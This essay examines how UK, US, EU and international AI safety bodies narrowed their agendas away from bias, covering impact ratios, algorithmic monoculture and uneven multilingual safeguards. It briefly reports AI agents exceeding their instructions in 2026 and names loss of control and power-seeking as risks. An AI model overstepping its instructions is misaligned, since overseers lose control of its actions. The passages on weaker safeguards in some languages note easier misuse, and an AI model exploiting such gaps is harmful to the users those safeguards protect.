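# Does Dropping Bias and Fairness from AI Safety Agendas Cause Harm?

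## What bias testing is, and how safety bodies narrowed their scope

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ten days later Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". AISI tests advanced AI models for the government, before and after companies release them. Bias, in this field, means a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or serves different groups of people, such as those defined by race, sex, age or disability.

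Other bodies made comparable changes. In March 2025 the experts drafting a code of practice for the European Union moved discrimination off the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The US government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI testing centre and later from the name of the attached industry consortium. In February 2026 the second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that some thirty governments support with expert advice, appeared without the first edition's material on bias.

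Each of these bodies has a safety agenda, a list of risks it commits to study or test. Security-focused evaluation now fills most of these agendas. It tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit a crime, and whether people could lose control of it. Critics say that harm to groups of people will go unmeasured as a result. Defenders reply that the regulators of employment, credit, health and policing are better placed to deal with such harm. Some US officials also say that fairness research, which defines, measures and tries to reduce bias, itself distorts AI systems.

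### What testers measure

Bias often starts in the data a model learns from. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament (Rough, 2026), describes how a model may train on data that under-represent certain groups, and gives the example of a diagnostic aid that works less well for patients from ethnic minorities. In that example, the tool serves some patients worse even though nobody is selecting or rejecting them.

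When an AI system helps select people, most of the terms used to describe bias come from US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the group they belong to, as when an employer's software marks down a CV because the applicant is a woman. Disparate impact means that a rule or tool looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another without adequate justification. For example, software that marks down every CV with a two-year gap doesn't use sex as a factor, but it may reject more mothers than fathers. The legal question is then whether the job really requires an unbroken career.

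Testers look for disparate treatment with a name-swap test. They give the system the same CV twice, change only the name or some other sign of group membership, and compare the two outputs. Disparate impact shows up only across many people, so testers examine how a tool's results differ between groups, an exercise known as a bias audit. The usual yardstick is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

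Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The tool in this example is exactly at that threshold. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

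The ratio takes no account of how many people the tester observed. If the tool in fact favoured nobody, samples of 100 men and 100 women would still show a gap of ten percentage points or more about 15% of the time. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the same rates would again give a ratio of 0.80, but chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than one sample in 100,000. The ratio also compares successes and ignores failures. If 99 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women pass a check, the women's ratio is 0.81, above the four-fifths threshold, although women fail twenty times as often as men. An auditor can use a low ratio to decide where to look, but not to judge whether the employer has a good reason for the rule that produced it.

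A security test measures how much a model can do, for instance whether it gives a novice real help with a pathogen, and compares the result with a threshold. A bias test compares what the model does for one group with what it does for another, and a very capable model may pass or fail it as easily as a weak one. Bias also depends more than capability does on who uses the model, because the deployer, not the developer, puts it to a purpose such as screening applicants. A general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks and that companies build into many different products, has no selection rate until someone uses it to select people. Both differences matter because several bodies narrowed their scope by organising their work around capabilities, or by passing responsibility from developers to deployers.

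### What it means to "deprioritise" bias

Critics of these changes often write that a body has "dropped" or "deprioritised" bias, but these words cover different acts. A body can remove bias from its remit, so its own staff stop working on it but others still can. It can keep bias on a list but make the work optional, which leaves the choice to the company being tested. Or a funder can stop paying for fairness research, which reduces the amount done no matter who holds the remit.

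The British institute and the International AI Safety Report took bias out of scope. The drafters of the EU code made it optional and then, in the final text, conditional. There is less evidence that funding was withdrawn. The British minister, the EU drafters and the International AI Safety Report announced no cut to fairness research when the lists changed, and the minister said a support programme would continue the work. An agenda can steer money without an announcement, since funders and researchers read it, but showing that this happened would require separate evidence.

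### The UK institute

Bias was in the British institute's remit from the start, at least officially. Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister in 2023, said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The newspaper reported that by the time the institute was renamed, its work extended beyond crime and security to AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safety measures work.

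Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute's work "won't change", but his department said it would no longer focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told The Independent that "any attention to bias in AI applications" had been cut from the renamed institute's scope. He said the government had earlier committed to tackling such risks through it, and he saw no clear plan to deal with them elsewhere. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the move another downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development.

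The government explained its position on 24 February, in a letter to the committee and a statement to both Houses of Parliament. In the letter, Kyle wrote that the institute will not focus on bias in future because his department deals with it by other means. But in the statement, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, presented the institute's priorities as unchanged. He wrote that the new name better reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that neither free speech nor "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" is at the centre of the team's work.

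Both sides' statements can be true. Sunak's promise shows that bias was part of the founding remit, while Kyle's statement is about priorities, and a subject can stay in a remit for years without being a priority. The activity Kyle disowned, deciding what counts as discrimination, is a job for legislatures and courts. A laboratory can measure how a model's outputs differ between men and women without deciding that. A list of bias tests that the institute ran in 2023 and 2024 and then stopped would settle the matter, but Kyle named none in either document, and neither did the critics quoted in The Independent. Bias was therefore plainly dropped from the remit, but it remains unproven that any actual testing stopped.

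Kyle replaced the institute's work on bias with work on crime, setting up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. His list of "serious AI risks with security implications" included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from, open or closed. The institute's new scope still includes harms to individuals, often people with little power, such as fraud and child abuse. It excludes two named subjects, bias and speech, which Kyle assigned to his own department's Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, the practice of checking that organisations adopt AI safely.

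Twenty months later, in October 2026, Rough describes the institute's job as still being to test new models for harmful capabilities. The UK still had no AI safety law. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government a power to make AI safety regulations, intended mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but it had not yet used that power. After a summer of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, ministers had also announced a team to respond to such events. Rough still begins the account of AI's risks with biased training data, so Parliament's own library continues to treat bias as an AI safety issue, although the institute has excluded it from its work.

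### The US testing centre and its consortium

The American changes are mostly to names, which are weaker evidence than a minister's letter. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose staff have begun to report informally to a White House office. The arrangement has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A centre that answers to political staff will also find it harder to publish the results of bias testing, a subject that divides the parties.

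In 2023, the Biden administration told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to create the consortium. It launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners to support "safe and trustworthy AI". In June 2026, NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National, NIST said that the new name reflects "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out President Trump's AI action plan. Six task groups will work on measurement science and evaluation. NIST also invited new members and said that the consortium would continue some of its earlier work, but did not specify which parts.

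In that account, NIST neither rules out work on bias nor commits to it. A task group on evaluation could measure differences between groups if its members wanted to, but the political setting makes this less likely. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. The administration has since told federal bodies and their partners to combat "ideological bias", by which it means something other than unequal results between groups. Still, the renamings alone do not prove that anyone has stopped a particular bias test. The safest description of the situation in the United States is that the word "safety" has gone, the stated aims have moved towards adoption, and the place of bias in the remaining work is undefined.

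### How discrimination moved through the EU code

The EU's case is the best documented because the drafters published each version. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary manual for meeting those duties. Independent experts wrote it at the European Commission's request, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The experts assumed that the systemic-risk chapter would apply to only five to fifteen companies.

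Whether discrimination counts as a "systemic risk" under the Act depends on how the definition is read. A systemic risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread at scale. Readers who stress fundamental rights and reach will conclude that discrimination is included, but those who stress frontier capabilities may well not.

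| Version | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN risks; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Compulsory, with a tighter definition |
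| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | CBRN risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a separate, optional list |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider, with further steps only if it meets set conditions |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) covers discrimination in a single line, which does little more than limit the risk to discrimination that is large-scale and illegal. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published by the Commission five weeks later, explains the risk in more detail. It attributes the risk to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, and describes two routes to harm. Many organisations might use models in high-stakes automated decisions about people, or developers might build products on a model and carry its discriminatory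 patterns into all of them. The second draft excludes lawful expression and deliberate misuse, which pre-empts some of the worry about policing speech.

The drafters also listed the considerations behind their choice of risks, including whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, whether major international frameworks recognise it, whether a developer can meaningfully assess it at the model level, and whether someone has already shown how to assess at least part of it. So in December 2024 the drafters kept discrimination on the compulsory list even though they were already considering whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether developers could assess it.

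By March the drafters had changed their minds. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, quotes their reason: the risks on the optional list are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports a related explanation, that developers cannot know all the uses to which others will put a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications on it should answer for human rights violations. Civil society groups protested in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that cited the new list's full title: "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

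The change mattered because developers had to define risk tiers only for the compulsory risks, according to the drafters' summary quoted in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). A tier is a level of danger set in advance, and a developer has to name one that it regards as unacceptable. CDT points out that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified, with no duty to ask what it had left out. A developer that did not select discrimination would therefore not have to define an unacceptable level of it or have outsiders assess it. Two of the three writers took part in the drafting process and the third had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary staffer, so they knew the text well but also had a stake in the outcome.

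The final code softens this somewhat. Zacherl (2025), a vice-chair of one of the drafting groups, reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice*, on an unofficial site. The code gives signatories two ways to identify a systemic risk. The first is automatic, since they must always assess CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For the second, they compile a list of risks that could stem from the model, drawing on five broad types. One type is risks to fundamental rights, for which the drafters give non-discrimination as an example. Signatories then analyse each risk on the list against three "essential characteristics". It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that use the model.

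Developers treat a risk that comes through the search much like the four compulsory ones. They write scenarios, run evaluations, estimate probability and severity, and may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accurately says that developers must assess four risks and are also expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. But the strength of that expectation depends on the filter.

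Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives women an impact ratio of 0.7 when ranking CVs. The risk has enough reach to qualify, since thousands of employers might use the model. But if older and weaker models show the same gap, the developer can reason that the risk is not specific to frontier capabilities and end the assessment. If the gap appears only in the most capable models, or widens as models grow, that reasoning fails and the developer must continue. CDT cites research in which larger models became more prejudiced against African-American English even as they understood the dialect better, so the gap could widen with scale. Whether the code requires a company to assess its model for discrimination therefore depends on how bias changes with scale, and the company makes the first judgment on that itself before it reports its assessment to the Commission's AI Office. In a statement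 published alongside the code, the drafters urged the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

The final code kept loss of control compulsory but not discrimination because the drafters saw loss of control as a frontier risk. Weak models can discriminate, and have done so for years, which makes the harm better established but also easier to leave out under this definition. The code's focus on capabilities does not explain the omission, since the drafters list "discriminatory bias" among the propensities that can give rise to systemic risk. The same list includes misalignment with human intent and power-seeking, which feed directly into loss of control.

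Under the code, a developer that learns its model led, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights must send the AI Office a first report within 15 days if the breach amounts to a serious incident. A company may therefore have to report a discriminatory outcome that it had no duty to test for before release. Gilbert + Tobin calls the final text an attempt to "split the difference", which seems fair. The drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, in which case the list would next be discussed in mid-2027.

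### The International AI Safety Report

Both the EU code's critics and the British minister cited the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, which covered the risks each of them emphasized. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cited it as proof of a growing expert consensus that bias is among the risks of general-purpose models. Kyle, in the same letter that removed bias from AISI's focus, cited its warning that dangers may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

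Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in a footnote that the second edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. In the foreword, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, explains that after extensive consultation the writers chose to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argues that careful analysis is most valuable there because uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report can complement other efforts, including the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI.

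The report does not claim that bias has become less serious. It notes that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit where the project began, recognised both particular safety risks at the frontier and wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The report covers the frontier risks and leaves fairness to others. It also goes beyond security, with chapters on the labour market, human autonomy and the unreliability of AI systems, which a national security agency would probably leave alone. The report selects risks for their novelty, so it has a chapter on whether AI will displace workers but none on whether it will turn down more applicants of one race than another.

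The report reviews research and runs no tests, so narrowing its scope doesn't directly stop any measurement of bias. But governments lose a summary of the evidence on bias in the document that many officials read first. Critics of the EU code also lose an argument. In March 2025 they could say the code departed from an international consensus, but in February 2026 the report, one of the main documents behind that consensus, limited its scope in a similar way.

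A small circle of people and institutions produced several of these lists, though, so their resemblance is not independent agreement. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU code. Daniel Privitera was a vice-chair of the same group and advised Bengio on the international report, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired another of the code's groups, was one of the report's senior advisers. The UK AI Security Institute supplies part of the report's secretariat. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content, and nothing suggests otherwise. Still, the second and third lists to leave out bias add less evidence than they would if unconnected people had written them.

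Governments outside that circle differ on what AI safety covers. In a foreword to the same report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose country hosted the 2026 AI summit, wrote that for India and the Global South AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency, commits developers of advanced AI to pay attention to harmful bias and discrimination. The AI Act takes much of its account of systemic risk from that code. These statements of principle show that bias remains part of AI safety in some official usage, but they don't show how much testing is done.

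### Company safety frameworks

Developers also write their own safety agendas. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with severe risks. It usually requires the company to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that the model has reached a certain dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of the frameworks are voluntary, though some jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

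*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, finds that the frameworks converge on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discriminatory harm. Without one, a framework would not oblige a company to act even if its model performed worse for one racial group or systematically disadvantaged Black users in housing or employment. The paper is advocacy as well as research, and it traces the omission to the intellectual origins of the AI safety movement, but its claim about the frameworks does not depend on that history.

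Silva names two exceptions, both in documents from 2025. NVIDIA, the chip maker, which also develops models, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. This is a milder consequence than the halt to release that other companies promise for weapons risks. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, has widened the range of harms it considers to include those from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes. Its customers may partly explain this, since they include banks and employers, which discrimination law already binds.

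Without a trigger, a company can still test for bias elsewhere in its work and publish the results, but it has no rule, set in advance, under which a bad result would delay a release. The EU code allows for such a rule. Under Zacherl's text, signatories define their tiers for the four compulsory risks by model capabilities, but they may use different criteria for other risks where tiers do not fit. A developer that accepted discrimination as a systemic risk of its model could therefore set a limit using impact ratios, and would then have to keep the model off the market until it judged the risk acceptable.

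## The case for keeping bias on the safety agenda

When the British institute changed its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in The Independent that the government risked "leaving a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact said it was "simply incorrect" not to treat bias and transparency as key to safe AI. CDT Europe, CDT's Brussels organisation, had already called the priorities in the first draft of the EU code "backwards" because the drafters put speculative risks ahead of ones that people face now.

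Silva and Oduro go further, arguing that whoever sets the scope of AI safety decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their view, the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who suffers and has little to do with severity. They are right that severity was not the only criterion, since the EU code's drafters also looked for a link to frontier capabilities and the second International AI Safety Report's writers looked for novelty. But those other criteria can explain the omissions without reference to race, and the report's writers also dropped copyright and the environment.

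Taken together, the critics' objections amount to an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems already discriminate, while many of the severe risks are still forecasts.
2. One general-purpose model sits behind many products, so one defect repeats in all of them.
3. Few bodies can examine a model before its release, so what they leave out may go untested.
4. Lists of compulsory risks decide what outside assessors look at and what deployers learn.
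5. Safeguards that work less well in some languages or dialects are unfair and insecure at once.

Even if all five are true, they show only that somebody should test for bias. To argue that a safety institute should do it, a critic must also show that the institute can do something better or earlier than a regulator, a university or the developer.

### Harm now and harm forecast

CDT Europe based its argument on developers' limited staff and money. In late 2024 it saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models increased the danger of weapons or cyberattacks much beyond what existing technology allowed, and it described loss of control as a "fuzzily conceptualised" risk. Researchers had meanwhile documented bias in general-purpose models many times. CDT Europe therefore asked the drafters to weigh the probability and severity of each risk explicitly, and to list the least speculative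 risks first. Several months later *Civil society's urgent warning*, the joint letter on the code's third draft, quoted the first International AI Safety Report, which included biased outputs among harms that are "already well established".

This argument still holds for bias, but its point about forecasts is weaker now. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had exceeded their instructions often enough for British ministers to announce a response team. Critics who rank risks by the strength of the evidence have to rank severe risks higher as evidence for them grows. They can still argue that bias belongs on the list, but it is harder to argue that it belongs above loss of control. CDT Europe asked others to weigh probability against severity but didn't do so itself, and the answer isn't obvious, because a certain, moderate harm may matter more or less than an unlikely, enormous one, depending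 on the numbers.

Much of the evidence of present harm also concerns systems that safety institutes do not test. Silva and Oduro cite face-analysis software that makes more errors on some groups, a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients, and language models prejudiced against speakers of a dialect. Only the language models are general-purpose. Such harm is a strong reason for someone to test AI for discrimination, but that doesn't have to be a body whose job is to examine the most advanced models.

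### One model behind many products

Critics of dropping bias from safety agendas point to the scale at which AI can spread it. A biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants, whereas a biased model may affect the applicants of every employer whose software uses it. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

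*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) was the first paper to model the idea formally. In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but when both use it, they hire worse people overall than if both had used their recruiters. This happens because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would have assessed the remaining applicants independently. This result is about the quality of hiring. The paper treats the possibility that some applicants are rejected everywhere as a separate and significant concern.

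Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, made that fear measurable. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose ten employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the tools err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same tool on the same application, the chance is 20%. The independent tools score 1 and the shared tool scores about two million. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would see no difference.

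Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the evidence on where is mixed. In experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building several systems on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies adapt to their own tasks, did not always have that effect, and the result depended on how the developers adapted the model. This complicates the critics' case, which is about shared models, although the models tested were far smaller than today's. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) later found that commercial systems in several fields tended to fail the same people, and that improving individual models mostly did not help.

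Using different models may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice test, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also simulated a market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, though some of them were probably unsuitable for the job.

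The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) followed 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. They counted applicants as rejected if the software did not recommend them, because recruiters were then unlikely to look at their applications.

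| Setting | Share rejected everywhere | Share if decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example: ten employers, one tool | 20% | 0.00001% |
| Kim and colleagues' simulation: 20 employers, mixed language models | about 20% | 0.3% |
| pymetrics applicants who applied for four positions | 10% | about 3% |
| pymetrics applicants who applied for ten positions | 4% | about 0.02% |

The independent shares for pymetrics are rough because they assume that every position rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%. The researchers' own comparison uses each position's actual rate, and it also shows more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce, however many positions they applied for. Few of these applicants were scored by exactly the same model twice, but pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so similar models scored the same results in similar ways.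 The researchers made the same comparison with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies with no common screening vendor. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that the shared vendor caused the excess in the pymetrics data.

Monoculture differs from bias, though. Across all pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also examined each position separately and found that about one in ten disadvantaged Black applicants by the four-fifths rule and by more than chance could easily explain. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. So one vendor, using largely the same games and the same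 method, produced unequal results for some jobs but not for most. An examiner who had tested only the shared parts could not have predicted which jobs would have unequal results. The 2022 experiments also showed larger effects on individuals than on racial groups. Monoculture can repeatedly shut out the same person for reasons unrelated to race or sex, and a test for bias would miss that.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), one of whom helped originate the monoculture argument, give the most careful reply to it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. In the ten-employer example, the number of jobs isn't fixed. Employers can hire everyone who passes, and more people pass somewhere when the tools differ. Hedden and Raghavan also construct cases where sharing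 an algorithm raises the risk that a whole group is left jobless, cases where it lowers the risk and cases where it makes no difference. Kim and colleagues found a benefit in a simulated market with a fixed number of jobs. When every employer used the same model, the applicants who got jobs got ones they liked better.

This reply works best for jobs, where one applicant's loss is another's gain, and much less well where nobody is competing. If a diagnostic aid misses an illness in patients of one ethnic group, no other patient is better off, and the same error in every hospital harms more people than an error in one.

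Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcomes all trace back to one ranking. This helps the critics, since testing the shared model could then be far cheaper than testing every product built on it. The pymetrics results limit this advantage, because some unequal outcomes may appear only in a particular use. But for defects in the model itself, scale is a good reason to test early and upstream. The duty to test then falls on whoever has access to the model, which could be a safety institute, a regulator or the developer.

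### Who sees a model before release

Safety institutes are among the few outsiders who test models before public release, which gives weight to Birtwistle's complaint that he saw no clear plan to deal with bias elsewhere. Dudfield warned that if the government turned away from questions such as what data developers use for training, it risked "outsourcing those critical decisions to the most powerful internet platforms". A spokesperson for Kyle's department told UKTN that the government would support regulators in tackling bias, but also repeated that bias had never been a priority for the institute, thereby conceding that the institute was never going to fill the gap.

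Some evidence suggests that developers will not fill the gap alone if safety agendas drop bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examines what developers and outsiders report about AI's effects on society. Developers reported least in areas where bad results could damage their reputation or attract regulators. Some interviewees gave more ordinary reasons for the low reporting, such as a shortage of staff and of meaningful tests. Outside evaluators covered part of what was missing, but lacked information they needed from developers. The near-zero scores in the study were for environmental impact, privacy and labour, so the study is weaker evidence about bias.

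However, outsiders can also test for bias after release. Anyone who can use a model can run a name-swap test, and Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models without any special access. Waiting until release is riskier when testing for help with weapons, because someone may misuse the model before an outsider tests it. For bias, early access gives testers more time and leverage, because a developer can still change a model that nobody depends on yet, whereas a correction after release may disrupt thousands of products. Early access matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

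Early access therefore gives critics their first argument that applies to institutes specifically. The argument holds only as long as no other public body has the same access, and only for defects that testers can detect before anyone has put the model to a particular use. A government could also meet the need without making the institute an authority on discrimination, either by letting an equality or employment regulator work alongside the institute's testers or by passing the results on.

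### What a compulsory list changes

CDT Europe predicted in 2024 that developers would prioritize whatever the EU code named, and might even read the order of its list as a ranking. The signatories of the joint letter, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed to what companies choose to address on their own. Among the company safety frameworks that the code's drafters had cited as models, the signatories found only one that aimed to address human rights and child sexual abuse content in a meaningful way.

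They also considered the consequences for companies that build on a model. A firm that makes CV-screening software with another company's model might find that the software scores women lower. To fix the problem, the firm needs to know whether the developer checked the training data for bias, and how. CDT pointed out that the third draft required developers to record such checks but not to show the firm the records. Developers did promise to share other information that the firm needed to understand the model, but CDT doubted that they would do so unless someone made them. The signatories thought that developers were now choosing risks rather than investigating them, and feared that they would refuse to pass on anything about a risk they had not selected.

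CDT adds that the firm may be unable to solve the problem alone. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk product must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the product is unlikely to remove it. Responsibility then falls on the firm rather than the developer, even though the developer is the one with the means to fix the bias.

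The politicians who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament and for the Council, which represents the member states, also protested. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, they wrote to the Commission that systemic risks are inherently "significant due to their reach", or because of their foreseeable effects, and need no further narrowing. CDT's reasoning for this view is that lawmakers used capability to identify models powerful enough to need extra rules. Once a model passes that threshold, its developer should assess every large-scale effect it might have on people, including familiar harms that its reach makes worse. On this view, the drafters wrongly applied the capability test again, to each individual risk.

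The negotiators can speak reliably about what they meant, but the code's drafters had to work with the agreed definition, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The final code also addresses part of the objection by requiring developers to consider discrimination before they can set it aside.

These arguments are about the people who write rules. The drafters of the EU code change what developers must do and what assessors check when they move a risk from one list to another. A British minister who removes bias from the institute's work does not change any developer's duties. The effects of listing a risk are therefore a strong reason to keep discrimination in codes and laws, but only an indirect reason to keep it in an institute's test programme, through the influence the institute's priorities may have on the next code.

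### Safeguards that protect some speakers less

The last premise fits the work of a safety institute most closely. Safeguards include a model's refusals of harmful requests and the filters that catch abusive or dangerous messages. If they work less well in one language, that is a fairness problem, because people who speak it get less protection from scams and abuse. It is also a security problem, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can do so more easily in that language.

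Government institutes have measured such gaps themselves. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which institutes and government-mandated offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two models in English and nine other languages. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in the other languages, with results within about 10 to 15% of those in English. These figures are only indicative, because the models were older, openly available ones and the main results came from single runs. But the UK AI Security Institute took part, and the results appeared eleven months after Kyle wrote that it would not focus on bias. The institute has therefore still worked on at least some unequal outcomes despite its change of remit.

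Safety guardrails aren't always strongest in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of models from five developers in ten languages. Of these, 22 were most vulnerable in English, including 16 from a single developer. Because the pattern differs between developers, testers have reason to check each model rather than assume that speakers of smaller languages always get the weakest protection.

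Safeguards can fail people by being too strict as well as by missing threats. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both failures often happen because automated systems judge a message by its words rather than by what the sender is doing. A request to keep a chat secret from a parent is a warning sign from an unknown adult but not from an older sibling planning a surprise, though the wording may be identical. A system that relies on words will miss threats phrased in unfamiliar ways and flag harmless speech that resembles abuse. Earlier research they review found that automated systems were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) likewise reports that filters disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when it does not mention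 race.

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, tested five moderation systems in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in the other two, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew with capability. Such a gap is relevant to the EU code, which lets a developer set aside a risk that is not specific to frontier capabilities. The result is a reason to look for the same pattern in frontier models, but it doesn't prove the pattern exists there because the five systems were content filters.

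A safeguard can also protect some groups better than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refused requests for toxic content less often when the target was a more dominant demographic group. An institute that reported only the average refusal rate would miss this difference.

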